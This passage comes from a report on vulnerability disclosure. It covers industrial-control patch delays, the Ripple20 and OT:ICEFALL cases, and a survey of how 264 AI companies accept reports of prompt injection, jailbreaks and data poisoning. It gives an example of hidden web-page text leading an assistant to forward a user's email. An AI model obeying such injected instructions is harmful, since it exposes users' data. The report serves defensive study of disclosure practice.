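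In a separate analysis, the security company Trend Micro and its Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, examined hundreds of flaws from 2015 and 2016 in the software that staff use to monitor and control a plant. SecurityWeek's *Average Patching Time for SCADA Flaws Is 150 Days* reports that vendors took about 150 days on average to release a patch. Some smaller vendors were much faster, while ABB and GE averaged more than 220 days. This count stops when the patch comes out, so the real difference from ICS-CERT's 128 days is larger than 22 days.

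Software vendors outside the industrial sector are also slow to repair vulnerabilities. In the same analysis, large software companies such as Microsoft and Adobe took just under 120 days, and makers of business software took 189. All these figures are averages with no measure of spread, an omission that Chemical Facility Security News had already criticised in ICS-CERT's statistics. A few very old cases could account for much of the difference between two vendors.

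### Who finds the flaws and who checks the fixes

The 2016 report also indicates how much the process relies on outsiders. Vendors reported only 33 of the 2,282 vulnerabilities counted that fiscal year, or 1.4%. But 1,878 of the total came from two reports that outsiders produced with automated scanning tools. Without those two reports, the vendors' share rises to about 8%. Even this probably understates what vendors find, because they can publish flaws in their own products without involving ICS-CERT.

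The two large reports concerned medical products from CareFusion and Philips, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Publishes 2016 Vulnerabilities Review* (2017). The article attributed the flaws to third-party software inside the products, and many were years old and had well-known exploits. Outsiders with a scanner found hundreds of old flaws that the manufacturers had either missed or left in place. An outsider can't scan the libraries inside a closed AI service this way.

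Excluding those two reports, vendors provided fixes for 363 of 394 confirmed flaws, or 92%. ICS-CERT recommended that vendors send each fix to the researcher who had found the flaw, since many researchers use tools that vendors don't have. Researchers confirmed only 54 of the 363 fixes, about 15%. ICS-CERT recorded no check by the researcher for the other 309.

Outsiders can hardly check repairs to a closed model, but the industrial process also worked largely without outside checks, at least before publication. Controller owners can still test a fix afterward, and vendors know this when they write the fix. ICS-CERT's figures wouldn't include those later tests.

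Vendors rejected only 10 reports that year. Engineers have little to dispute when they can watch a controller crash. Rejections would probably be more common with AI, where the parties may disagree about what counts as a flaw.

The agency's totals also call for some caution. ICS-CERT's annual review for 2016 reported 305 coordinated vulnerabilities, while its coordination report for the same fiscal year gave 2,272. The two scanner reports explain most of the gap, but excluding them still leaves a total of 394, compared with 305 in the annual review. The later report counted only closed tickets, which may explain the remaining difference.

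### How long flaws stay in products

*Catch Me If You Can* (Thomas, Gardiner and colleagues, 2020) measured how long flaws had existed in Siemens equipment before anyone published them. The study began with 424 CVE records for Siemens industrial products and removed those that concerned only application software, which left 207 about devices and their built-in software. For 165 of these, Siemens' website gave the release date of an affected version, and the study counted the days from that date until the CVE record appeared.

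The average was 1,897 days, or about 5.2 years (the paper's abstract gives 5.3). Many records cover several products with different release dates, so the average is 3.8 years if counted from the most recent release and 6.6 years if counted from the oldest. In the most extreme cases, an affected product had gone on sale 22 years earlier.

Thomas and colleagues call this the time a flaw spent "in the wild", though they don't mean that attackers were using it. The count ends at publication, so it includes both the time before the researcher found the flaw and the months that Siemens and the researcher then spent on the report, the repair and any embargo. Someone else may also have found the flaw earlier and not reported it.

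More serious flaws didn't come to light sooner. The correlation between a flaw's age and its severity score was practically zero (−0.024). Flaws caused by an apparently simple mistake, missing authentication, where a device doesn't check who is giving it commands, had also existed for more than six years on average.

The study covers only Siemens, which the researchers chose because it had the most CVE records of any vendor. They note that it has so many partly because of its large market share and its greater effort to report flaws. A vendor that publishes less might have older flaws that nobody has counted. The researchers also left out some discontinued products because they couldn't find the release dates.

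Thomas and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others of more than 100,000 industrial devices visible on the public internet. Operators patched about half of them within 60 days of a vulnerability's disclosure. Devices behind a firewall may follow a different pattern, since attackers can't reach them as easily and their owners may feel less urgency to patch.

A hosted AI service avoids this delay, which gives closed AI a clear advantage over controllers.

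### How accurately the records name products

Operators use software to match CVE records against their inventory. This software relies on a list of affected products in a standard format called Common Platform Enumeration. When Thomas and colleagues did their study, staff at the US National Vulnerability Database wrote these lists, and vendors had no formal way to contribute.

The researchers compared each list with the written description in the same record. The two agreed in 143 of the 207 records (69%). In 34 records, about one in six, the list omitted products that the description named, so an operator who relied on automatic alerts could have missed the flaw. The other 30 lists were more detailed than the description, usually because they named individual variants of a product family.

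One record described 64 affected devices but listed only 46. Two others misspelled Honeywell as "Honeweyll", so software searching for the correct name would have missed both.

The database's product lists also went out of date. Siemens often discovers after publication that a flaw affects more of its products, and then revises its own advisory. Thomas and colleagues looked at 11 records that each covered more than 15 Siemens products. Siemens had revised its advisories for 10 of them, but the database's staff hadn't updated any of the product lists.

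Some severity scores were also wrong. Thomas and colleagues cite the industrial security firm Dragos, which found mistakes in 32% of the scores it checked in 2018 and 19% in 2019.

These comparisons can only detect disagreement, so a record would have counted as correct if its description and list omitted the same product. The data also end in April 2020, before NIST cut back its work on the database.

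Naming the affected product would be even harder for hosted models. Experts produced incomplete lists even when using the version numbers that Siemens publishes. Users of a closed model often don't know which version they are using, so a record would be only as accurate as the information the AI company chose to supply.

### How many flaws CISA's advisories cover

CISA publishes more industrial advisories than ever, but they cover a shrinking share of what vendors disclose. Forescout (2026) counted 508 advisories in 2025, the first year with more than 500, and they covered 2,155 CVEs. In 2011, 67 advisories covered 103 CVEs. Forescout used data from the ICS Advisory Project, which also tracks notices directly from 268 vendors and national response teams.

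In 2025, only 22% of the vulnerabilities in those direct notices had a CISA advisory, compared with 58% in 2024 and 40% in 2023. Of the 2025 vulnerabilities without an advisory, 61% had a high or critical severity score.

Forescout has a commercial interest in this finding. It sells security products whose vulnerability database draws mainly on vendors' advisories, and it recommends that operators look beyond CISA. The percentages also vary too much to establish a trend. The share could have fallen from 58% to 22% because CISA took on fewer cases, because vendors published many more flaws themselves, or both. CISA issued a record number of advisories that same year, so the increase in vendors' own notices probably explains much of the fall.

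The 22% also doesn't measure CISA's whole output, because CISA's 2025 advisories must have covered many flaws that weren't among that year's direct notices. The direct notices covered 6,737 vulnerabilities over about three years. Even if all of them had appeared in 2025, 22% would be fewer than 1,500, well below the 2,155 CVEs in CISA's advisories.

Vendors still publish the flaws that have no CISA advisory, but an operator has to know where to look. In 2025, those flaws came from 134 vendors. Industrial disclosure is moving from one central list towards many company websites. AI disclosure has started out spread across companies, with each running its own channel.

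### Whether an advisory helps someone who can't patch

In a review by Huff and colleagues, eight analysts checked whether vendors offered a patch, a machine-readable notice or a workaround for each entry in CISA's catalogue. They found specific alternatives to patching for only 13.4% of the entries. Another 70.4% had an advisory with no workaround, 11.3% had no advisory, and 5% had advice too general to act on, such as a list of good security habits.

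Few of the entries were for industrial control software, so the 13.4% mostly reflects operating systems, browsers and network equipment. Controller makers might do better or worse.

The researchers then tried to write the missing advice themselves, using public descriptions of how each attack works. They produced 252 workarounds for 198 vulnerabilities. The most common was to divide the network so that an attacker can't reach the vulnerable machine. The researchers rated how effective they expected these workarounds to be but didn't test them in a plant. Their results still suggest that vendors could often have given more advice than they did.

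Customers of a closed AI service can't patch it, so the only practical advice an advisory could give them is a workaround. For example, they might stop the model from reading outside documents until the company repairs the flaw. If AI companies' advisories resembled the ones in this study, most would not include a workaround.

### The missing dates

In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to determine how quickly vendors act from the dates in public records. They work at Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center, which runs a public service that combines CVE records, advisories from 53 providers and several lists of exploited flaws. In November 2026 they examined all 3,758 vulnerabilities in their copy of the data that had evidence of exploitation.

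Calculating a vendor's response time requires the dates when the vendor received the report and acknowledged it. None of the 3,758 records had either date. Publication dates were available for 98%, but only 590 records, or 15.7%, had a dated fix. Red Hat and Microsoft accounted for 532 of those fixes, so the results provide very little information about industrial vendors.

About a quarter of the vulnerabilities without a dated fix had a link labelled as a patch, but the record didn't give the patch's release date, so a missing date doesn't mean there was no fix. The study also covers only exploited flaws, and only the data that one installation of the service held on one day.

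Even the available dates were unreliable. In the first version of the analysis, 40% of the supposed exploitation dates were the dates when someone published attack code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could trace and correct the error because they had kept the source of every date.

Another problem is that advisories change over time, especially industrial ones, which vendors update for years as new flaws emerge in a product's third-party components. In one case, an advisory first published in 2024 included a vulnerability from 2026, so the time from disclosure to patch was calculated as 744 days instead of 21.

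A standard format for these dates already exists in a draft extension to the GCVE system, a decentralised alternative for numbering vulnerabilities. The extension has fields for when the vendor received a report, acknowledged it and released a fix, so publishers would only have to fill them in.

ICS-CERT could publish its figures because it opened the tickets and knew the date each vendor heard about a flaw. In 2020, Thomas and colleagues referred to its 2016 report as the last one, so the best public evidence on how long industrial coordination takes is about ten years old. AI companies could avoid this gap by publishing these dates from the start, without revealing anything about their models.

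### The condition of the CVE Program and the US database

Two US-funded services support the whole system, the CVE Program and NIST's National Vulnerability Database. Both have had serious trouble since 2024.

The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE Program under a government contract. In April 2025, CISA extended that contract only just before it expired. A lapse could have interrupted the numbering system that vendors and security tools worldwide rely on.

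The Program survived, and Congress has since taken an interest in making it more stable. A plan reported in June would write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning against rules that could make the Program less adaptable (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law could settle who is responsible for the Program, but Congress would still have to fund it.

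In September 2026, CISA published a white paper that defines four dimensions of record quality, according to *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026). Outside experts complained that the paper doesn't deal with software identifiers and that CISA hasn't released its baseline measurements, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). The first complaint concerns the same kind of product naming that failed in the Siemens records. Without a baseline, nobody outside CISA can check whether the records are improving.

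CISA is also replacing its platform for coordinating cases. The new one, VINCE-NT, automates more of the work, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026).

The database is in worse shape, because NIST fell behind in early 2024 and spent two years trying to catch up. In April 2026 it cut back on severity scores and decided to concentrate its other additions, such as product lists, on the most critical vulnerabilities (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). A flaw in a specialised controller may not qualify, and operators' software may then be unable to match it to their equipment unless the vendor supplies a proper product list. AI companies that start filing CVE records now would face the same limit, and couldn't count on NIST to correct or complete what they submit.

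On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should modernise the National Vulnerability Database. It posed 30 questions and accepted answers until 13 October, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). Some questions concerned basic parts of the system. NIST asked whether the present identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026).

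NIST has begun building an AI system to help fill in the records. In response to NIST's request for comments, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) goes further than automating the existing work and proposes four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system. The comment period has closed, and the request didn't commit NIST to adopting any of the ideas it received.

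## Case reports of flawed components inside many vendors' controllers

A flaw in a shared component is harder to disclose than one in a single maker's own code. Someone has to find out which products contain the component, and the fix has to pass through every company between the component's author and the plant. The best-documented case is Ripple20, a set of 19 flaws in a networking library from Treck, a small company in Cincinnati. The library is a TCP/IP stack, which devices use to exchange data over a network. Makers of industrial controllers, printers and infusion pumps had built it into their products for about two decades.

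### How JSOF found the flaws

JSOF, a security company in Jerusalem, began part-time research on Treck's library in September 2019. *False Alarms and Close Calls* (Critchley and Latonick, 2020) explains that JSOF first discovered a flaw in a device, traced it to the library and then found more flaws there. Treck's code is proprietary, but the researchers could examine it in equipment that contained it.

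One of the most serious flaws, CVE-2020-11896, was an error in how the library measured incoming messages. Networks split large messages into fragments, and one message can travel inside another. According to Forescout's *Ripple20 Vulnerability*, when the outer message arrived in fragments but the inner one was whole, the library reserved only enough memory for the first fragment, then copied in all of them. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory with data the attacker had chosen. JSOF used this flaw to run its own code on a network device from Digi International. It used a second flaw, in the part of the library that looks up internet addresses, to take over a backup power supply from Schneider Electric and switch off the outlet.

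Treck had already removed four of the 19 flaws in routine updates between 2007 and 2014, according to JSOF's *19 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Amplified by the Supply Chain*. One of the four had the maximum severity score of 10. Treck fixed it in June 2009, but devices built on older versions still had it eleven years later.

### Getting Treck to respond

Treck served a niche clientele and didn't normally deal with the public. As far as JSOF could tell, no independent researcher had ever examined its products. JSOF eventually found an email contact and reported a critical flaw, but heard very little back. It later learned that Treck was discussing the report with its legal advisers, and noticed litigation lawyers looking up JSOF's staff on LinkedIn.

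JSOF then asked several companies it knew to be using the library, including Digi, HP, Intel and Quadros, to put it in touch with the right people. After that, Treck cooperated. This account is JSOF's, but CERT/CC's *Treck IP stacks contain multiple vulnerabilities* also credits Treck with working closely with the coordinators. Treck was a small firm that had never received such a report, so its early suspicion is understandable. Overcoming that suspicion took pressure from paying customers, which JSOF could ask for only because it had identified some of them.

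The two companies agreed on a standard 90-day period. Forescout, which helped with the case, says the first reports went to vendors in February 2020. Treck had a fix by 30 March, about 45 days before the deadline, and sent its customers a confidential advisory. Some vendors then asked for more time, some because of COVID-19, and JSOF postponed publication twice. JSOF complained that certain companies seemed more worried about their brand than about patching.

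JSOF and the coordinators published on 16 June 2020, 78 days after the fix. Most of the embargo was therefore spent getting the fix into other companies' products. Treck couldn't do this for them because each company had to build the corrected library into its own firmware (the device's built-in software) and issue an update.

Treck seems to have made money from the disclosure, because several customers renewed their support contracts to get the fix. JSOF offers this as a lesson for other small vendors that fear security reports.

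### Finding out who had the code

Treck couldn't give JSOF a list of its customers because it had signed non-disclosure agreements with them. It had to notify them itself, and JSOF couldn't check whether Treck had missed anyone.

A complete list of Treck's customers would still have left out many affected companies. Shlomi Oberman, JSOF's chief executive, said in SC Media's *Ripple20 bugs in scores of IoT devices reveal third-party code dangers* that many affected vendors had bought from a client of Treck and had never dealt with Treck. Digi, for example, sells a network port that contains Treck's code. A controller maker that uses this port needs to know that Digi uses Treck's code to realise that it has a problem.

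Treck also licensed the library as source code, so buyers could edit it, rename it or include it in something larger. Some of those buyers later changed owners, and the history of the code was lost in company archives. CISA's *Treck TCP/IP Stack (Update I)* lists seven other names for the library.

One of those names, Kasago, belongs to a separate branch of the code. In the 1990s Treck worked with a Japanese company, Elmic Systems (now Zuken Elmic). After they parted, Treck sold its own version in the United States and Elmic sold Kasago in Asia. JSOF found no sign of contact between the two firms before its report. Zuken Elmic's customers wouldn't have appeared on Treck's list, and Treck had no reason to warn them.

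JSOF wrote to Zuken Elmic early on, partly in Japanese, but the company stopped replying after a few emails. CERT/CC then brought in its Japanese counterpart, JPCERT/CC, which took over contact with Zuken Elmic and its customers. Zuken Elmic eventually confirmed that some of the flaws were in Kasago too.

To find the remaining vendors, JSOF identified network signatures, which are patterns in how devices using Treck's code communicate. The security companies Forescout and CyberMDX looked for these signatures in their clients' networks, and Forescout found more than 90,000 matching devices from over 50 vendors. National coordinators, including CISA and Israel's response team, also contacted companies that might have the code. JSOF says the search with the security companies worked well but began late.

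### What happened after publication

On the day after publication, Sophos' *Ripple20 bugs set off wave of security problems in millions of devices* listed 15 vendors with affected products and another 57 still investigating. Some took more than a year. Pepperl+Fuchs' *VDE-2021-028* (2021), which covers the company's distance sensors that contained Treck's code through Digi, came out in August 2021, 14 months later. An attack could make the sensors drop their connections or disappear from the network. CISA added IDEC, another maker of industrial equipment, to its advisory in September 2024, more than four years after publication.

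The embargo did little good for the owners of such products, because the flaws could have been public for months or years by the time a maker confirmed that its product had them.

Attackers used at least one of the 19 flaws. CISA added CVE-2020-11899 to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in March 2022, as Forescout noted later that year. But in the September 2024 version of its Treck advisory, CISA still said it knew of no public exploitation of these flaws. An operator who read only the advisory would not have learned that attackers had exploited any of them.

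### One flaw with different effects

Critchley and Latonick of Finite State, a company that sells firmware analysis, tested how much damage the flaws could do on devices that JSOF hadn't examined. They took 20 firmware images from five vendors, all containing Treck's library, ran each image on a simulated device, and sent it the malicious messages.

None of the 20 images let the researchers take control. For CVE-2020-11896, an extra check in the code stopped the overflow, and the oldest image with this check dated from 2014. Some of the devices froze instead. The address-lookup flaw needs an optional feature that only two of the images had, and in those two it leaked information. The researchers could reproduce a takeover only on the devices JSOF had used, and neither of the two takeovers worked on both devices.

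They concluded that JSOF had greatly exaggerated the effects. Twenty images from five vendors are too few to show that, since JSOF estimated that hundreds of millions of devices contained the library. A frozen controller can also stop a plant. But the test shows that makers and operators applied the severity scores of the worst-affected devices to all the others.

According to Critchley and Latonick, this led makers to patch devices that didn't need it and to introduce new flaws in their hurry. Many had announced that their products were vulnerable without saying what an attacker could do. The researchers found one vendor, Aruba Networks, that listed the effect of each flaw on its own devices, and none of the flaws allowed an attacker to take over those devices. A shared CVE number helps people find products with the same code, but someone still has to test what the flaw does in each product.

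### When the vendor calls it a design choice

Nobody disputed that the memory overwriting in Treck's library was a bug. Many controllers have weaknesses that are much easier to defend as intended behaviour. For example, they may accept new firmware from any machine on the network because the designers assumed that only authorised engineers would be connected. About ten years before OT:ICEFALL, the security firm Digital Bond studied such equipment and described it as "insecure by design".

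Forescout published OT:ICEFALL in June 2022 to show how common these weaknesses still were. The first release covered 56 flaws in equipment from ten vendors. CISA (2022) published accompanying advisories and listed four groups of flaws: insecure engineering protocols, weak cryptography or login schemes, insecure firmware updates, and built-in functions that let an attacker run code. An attacker could use 38% of the flaws to obtain login details, 21% to alter the firmware, and 14% to run code on the device.

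Some of these products had security features that didn't work. *Concluding OT:ICEFALL* (Wetzels and Hassanien, 2023) describes a login scheme in Emerson's ControlWave controllers. The controller sends the engineer's computer an encryption key, which the computer uses to encrypt the password before sending it back. Anyone listening to the exchange gets both the key and the encrypted password, so they can decrypt it. The default setup of a Siemens control-room product used to check the password on the user's own machine, so an attacker could skip the check by sending commands straight to the server.

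By June 2023 the project had found 61 flaws in products from 13 vendors. In *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, an academic account of the work, Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) report that they inspected 45 product families and found at least one trivial vulnerability in every system.

Despite this, 74% of the affected product families had some form of security certification. Forescout blames evaluations with a narrow scope, unclear definitions of security, and tests that mostly check whether a function works. A certifier can confirm that a controller asks for a password without trying to get past it. Wetzels and Hassanien add that some vendors had certified development processes but had designed these products before they were certified. A buyer could easily assume that the certificate covered the products as well as the process.

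These weaknesses often had no CVE number. A vendor that regards an unprotected command as a feature has no reason to number it, and may expect the operator to keep attackers off the network. There may also be no quick fix, since adding a login can mean changing the protocol that all the other equipment uses. Forescout argues that the weaknesses should get numbers anyway, because operators need to know how a device is insecure. A controller that reveals its password calls for different precautions from one that accepts anyone's firmware, and a general warning about old equipment doesn't tell operators which they have.

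Attackers can abuse a function even if the vendor intended it. Forescout cites the malware Industroyer2 and INCONTROLLER, which both abuse such built-in capabilities. Forescout's own researchers needed between one day and two weeks of one person's work to decipher a single proprietary protocol. AI developers can make the same "design choice" argument about a model that follows instructions in a web page, but, as with controllers, the argument doesn't reduce the harm to a user who loses an email as a result.

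Getting the vendors to publish advisories took persistence. Forescout notified most of them on 10 March 2022 and went public 103 days later. Wetzels and Hassanien found that advisories appeared an average of 75 days after Forescout went public and 178 days after the notification. They counted each row of their table as one case, even where a row covers two or three vendors that published advisories on the same day. Counting those vendors separately lowers the average delay after Forescout went public to about 59 days. But both the 75-day and 59-day averages leave out Emerson's Ovation system, which still had no advisory a year after Forescout went public.

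A few slow cases account for much of the average. Three vendors published on the day of the announcement, but Schneider Electric took another 322 days to publish a flaw in its power meters. The meters sent user names and passwords unencrypted with every message. Forescout had withheld the details at the company's request. Schneider's repair added an encrypted connection but left it off by default. Motorola never replied to Forescout, so CISA handled that disclosure.

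### Fixes that stop partway

CODESYS is software that runs the plant's control program in equipment from hundreds of manufacturers. OT:ICEFALL covered CODESYS and two companies that build it into their controllers, Festo and WAGO. When the developer of CODESYS corrects a flaw, each manufacturer has to notice, add the correction to its own firmware and persuade plants to install it.

A silent fix can break this chain at the first step. Wetzels and Hassanien mention CVE-2020-12522, a flaw affecting WAGO controllers that became public in 2020 but had been silently patched in 2017. For three years, operators with the older version had no public notice of why they should update.

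The same researchers then found two new flaws in a WAGO controller with firmware from February 2022. Either flaw lets a logged-in attacker crash the device, which someone must then restart by hand. They traced both to how WAGO had integrated an older generation of CODESYS, so the flaws affect more models than the one they tested. Similar faults in the code that reads incoming messages had surfaced several times since 2019. Fixing each reported fault had evidently not prompted anyone to check the rest of that code.

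Part of the problem at Festo was the default settings. A list of advisories at GCVE includes a Festo notice about an "unsafe default Codesys configuration" in multiple products. Better code from the component's author doesn't help much if the controller ships with its protections turned off. Festo published its notices with Forescout's announcement in November 2022, but the list also includes a CISA advisory on two of the same controllers with a 2025 number. If it covers the same flaws, operators who relied on CISA heard about them almost three years late.

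CODESYS published an advisory on weak encryption on 23 November 2022 and released the patch 21 days later. Its customers, the controller makers, could not begin their part of the fix until then.

The clearest example of a lost fix comes from Project Memoria, which Forescout started after helping with Ripple20 because its researchers suspected that other networking libraries had similar flaws. The researchers and their partners reported 97 flaws in 14 libraries, including Ripple20, according to Forescout's *Concluding Project Memoria*.

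One of these was in IPnet, a library owned by Wind River. The security firm Exodus Intelligence found the flaw in 2016, and Wind River patched it without a CVE number. Forescout rediscovered it in 2020 and spent months, with CERT/CC's help, convincing Wind River to assign one. Once it did, other companies checked their products. Advisories followed for ABB and Rockwell controllers, infusion pumps, hospital equipment and Siemens gas turbines, all for the flaw Wind River had fixed about five years earlier.

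A silent fix in a component therefore does more harm than one in a finished product, because the component's buyers are companies whose engineers could act on a warning, and only those companies can warn the plants. Secrecy also doesn't reliably keep the flaw from attackers, since Forescout found the IPnet flaw without knowing about the earlier discovery.

Incomplete fixes can also spread. Wetzels and Hassanien list cases in which Siemens, Mitsubishi and the medical company BD adopted a component's patch that hadn't fully solved the problem, and later had to deal with a "new" vulnerability. They suspect that vendors often test a patch only against the researcher's sample attack, which a patch can stop without fixing the underlying cause.

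### How many vendors answered

Project Memoria identified 422 device vendors that might be using the vulnerable libraries. By late 2021, 81 had published a response. Of these, 36 said the flaws affected their products, 41 said they didn't, and four were still investigating. Among the 36, ten had decided not to provide patches and three were working on them.

Forescout concluded that only 5.5% of the vendors had patched, or 23 of 422, but that total includes 41 vendors that had nothing to patch. Of the 36 vendors that admitted having the flaws, 23 (64%) had released fixes. The true rate is unknown because 341 vendors published nothing, and some of them may have told their customers privately.

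The silence of the 341 vendors is a problem even if most of them turn out to be unaffected, because an operator with their equipment can't tell whether the maker has checked the product, has found a flaw and kept quiet, or has never heard of the library. A year later, only 14 more vendors had responded, bringing the total to 95.

Some responses were of little use. In August 2022, 319 days after Forescout first shared its findings, the medical company Nihon Kohden wrote in a public letter that "some Nihon Kohden devices" used an affected operating system. It didn't name the devices or the flaws, or tell customers what to do. BD published a notice about its infusion pumps but called the NAME:WRECK flaws "WRECK" and didn't link to the research. Nobody collected these notices in one place, so Forescout began keeping its own list and often found advisories months after they came out.

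Siemens was the only vendor to report affected products in every phase of the project. Forescout reads this as a sign that Siemens has a mature security team, which fits Thomas and colleagues' explanation of Siemens' many CVE records.

### What component lists add, and what they miss

After Ripple20, Oberman recommended that manufacturers require a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. With such lists, a controller maker could have searched for Treck's name on the day it received the warning, and a plant could have done the same on the day of publication. The lists would also have got around Treck's non-disclosure agreements, because customers could have found out that they used Treck's software without Treck naming them.

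This works only if every firm in the supply chain passes on its component list. A maker that records only "Digi network port" will still miss the code inside the port. The maker also has to know that Kasago and Treck's library share a history, or it will search for "Treck" and miss Kasago.

Version numbers can also be unreliable. Critchley and Latonick found that makers had updated Treck's library piece by piece, so one device could contain parts of several versions. The version label in the finished firmware was sometimes wrong or missing. A 2024 firmware study announced through Business Wire found that some vendors had patched known flaws without changing the component's version number, while others had introduced new flaws with their own patches. A list based on version numbers would wrongly flag the patched components and could miss the new flaws.

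A list also can't show whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. All 20 images in Finite State's test contained the library, but 18 lacked the optional feature behind the address-lookup flaw. Makers can publish a "not affected" statement so that a plant doesn't stop its pumps for an update it doesn't need. Ideally, the statement is machine-readable, refers to the CVE number and gives the reason. More than half of the vendors that responded to Project Memoria made some statement of this kind.

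But the statement is only as reliable as the maker's own test, and Critchley and Latonick say that most product security teams lack the tools to test properly. JSOF recorded which vendors denied having the flaws, so that people could hold them accountable if someone later proved them wrong. Someone can disprove a denial about a controller by testing its firmware, but a customer of a closed AI service would have to take the company's word for both the list of components and the claim that a flaw in one of them doesn't matter.

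### How many firms to tell

The industrial security firm Dragos has a policy of telling only the original manufacturer about a flaw, even when other firms have built the faulty part into their products. The manufacturer then has to warn its customers.

There are good reasons for this. The manufacturer usually knows of more buyers than the researcher does, and can send them the warning and the fix together. Researchers don't have to choose which affected companies deserve an early warning, and the flaw is easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it.

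A simple illustration, with invented numbers, gives an idea of how much that last point matters. Suppose that 50 firms know about a flaw and that each has a 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo. The chance that a given firm keeps the secret is 0.99, so the chance that at least one of the 50 leaks is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. With ten firms it would be about 10%, and with all 422 vendors from Project Memoria almost 99%.

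The calculation assumes that every firm is equally likely to leak and that leaks are independent. Neither assumption is quite true. If leaks have a common cause, such as a break-in at a shared mailing list, they will tend to happen together, which makes the chance of at least one lower than 39%. The result also depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is a guess. At 0.1% per firm, the risk with 50 firms falls to about 5%. A longer embargo would raise the risk, because each firm would have more time to make a mistake.

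JSOF's account of Ripple20 mentions no leak before 16 June, although many companies had known about the flaws for months. One case can't show how likely leaks are, since most such embargoes would hold even at a 39% risk.

Ripple20 is also the best argument against telling only the manufacturer. Treck hardly responded until its customers intervened, and Dragos's policy would have prevented JSOF from asking them to. Treck could reach its direct customers but often not the firms that had bought from them, and it had no contact with Kasago's users. If JSOF had told only Treck, everyone Treck couldn't reach would have learned of the flaws from the public announcement, at the same time as attackers.

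A researcher could first report the flaw to the component's manufacturer, then bring in a coordinator after a fixed time, or earlier if the manufacturer doesn't answer. The coordinator could then warn other firms in stages, beginning with those whose equipment would do the most damage if it failed. Firms warned later would have less time to prepare, but hundreds of companies would know about the flaw for only a short time before it became public.

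Keeping the group small doesn't stop other people from finding the flaw on their own. While JSOF was working with Treck, it learned that someone else had anonymously reported two more flaws in the same library, which became part of the 19.

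## Surveys of AI companies' disclosure policies, and proposals for a shared system

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for a channel for reporting flaws at 264 AI companies and found none at 96 of them, or 36%. Companies that do take reports often exclude jailbreaks, and there is little sign that they warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness. Several researchers have proposed shared systems to close these gaps. AI companies also now find many flaws in other firms' software, so they have had to write rules for when they report a flaw and are waiting for the supplier to act.

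### What 264 AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues took their list of companies from the market research firm Gartner, which tracks AI products in nine categories. For each company, they searched its website, the main bug bounty platforms, and a directory of security.txt files, which list websites' security contacts. They found 168 policies. About 40% of the companies paid for reports through a bug bounty, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and 8% gave only a contact address.

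Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by subject. Two of them sorted the same 100 passages separately and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect). Companies that develop models did better than average, and 48% of them mentioned AI flaws. Only 8% of them had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science platforms.

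The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions) | 10 | 4 |
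| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Of the issues that policies mentioned, hallucinations and jailbreaks were the most likely to be out of scope. More companies excluded harmful output, but nearly as many accepted it. These counts are small, so the percentages would change noticeably if a few companies changed their policies.

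Companies gave several reasons for excluding flaws. Eight wanted evidence of real impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five said such problems couldn't be reproduced reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty because the company can't fix them directly. That is a reasonable argument against paying for each report, but the problem can still be recorded, just as controller makers publish advisories for some flaws they can't patch.

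Most companies seem to care more about a flaw's consequence than its cause. If hidden text on a web page gets an assistant to forward someone's email, the finder could report this as prompt injection or as unauthorised access to data. No policy in the study excluded unauthorised access, so the finder would do better to begin the report with the theft of the email.

Piao and colleagues found 33 bug bounties with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for ordinary vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious ordinary vulnerability.

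### Proactive, silent and restrictive companies

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three profiles. The 46 companies in the "proactive" profile tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29 just add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, exclude AI flaws from their main programme but offer a separate, unpaid channel.

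The largest profile, "silent", has 115 companies whose policies don't mention AI. A researcher can still report an AI flaw to them and may well get a response. For example, the code editor company Cursor has fixed prompt injection flaws even though its policy doesn't mention AI. For 49 of the silent companies, the bug bounty platform has added AI categories to the reporting form, so a researcher can select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the company accepts such reports.

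The label "restrictive" is misleading for most of the 103 companies in that profile. Only seven refuse AI reports, and the other 96 have no reporting channel for any kind of flaw. Many of those are probably young companies that haven't set one up. The counts also appear inconsistent, because only 48 policies supposedly mention AI flaws, but the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports total 53. Some of the seven may exclude an AI product without discussing flaws in it, which could explain the difference.

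The data end in August 2025, when policies were changing quickly. The researchers counted 205 changes to the AI parts of policies since 2018, most of them in the last few years. They also couldn't see the rules of ten private bug bounties.

### How the policies compare with incidents and research

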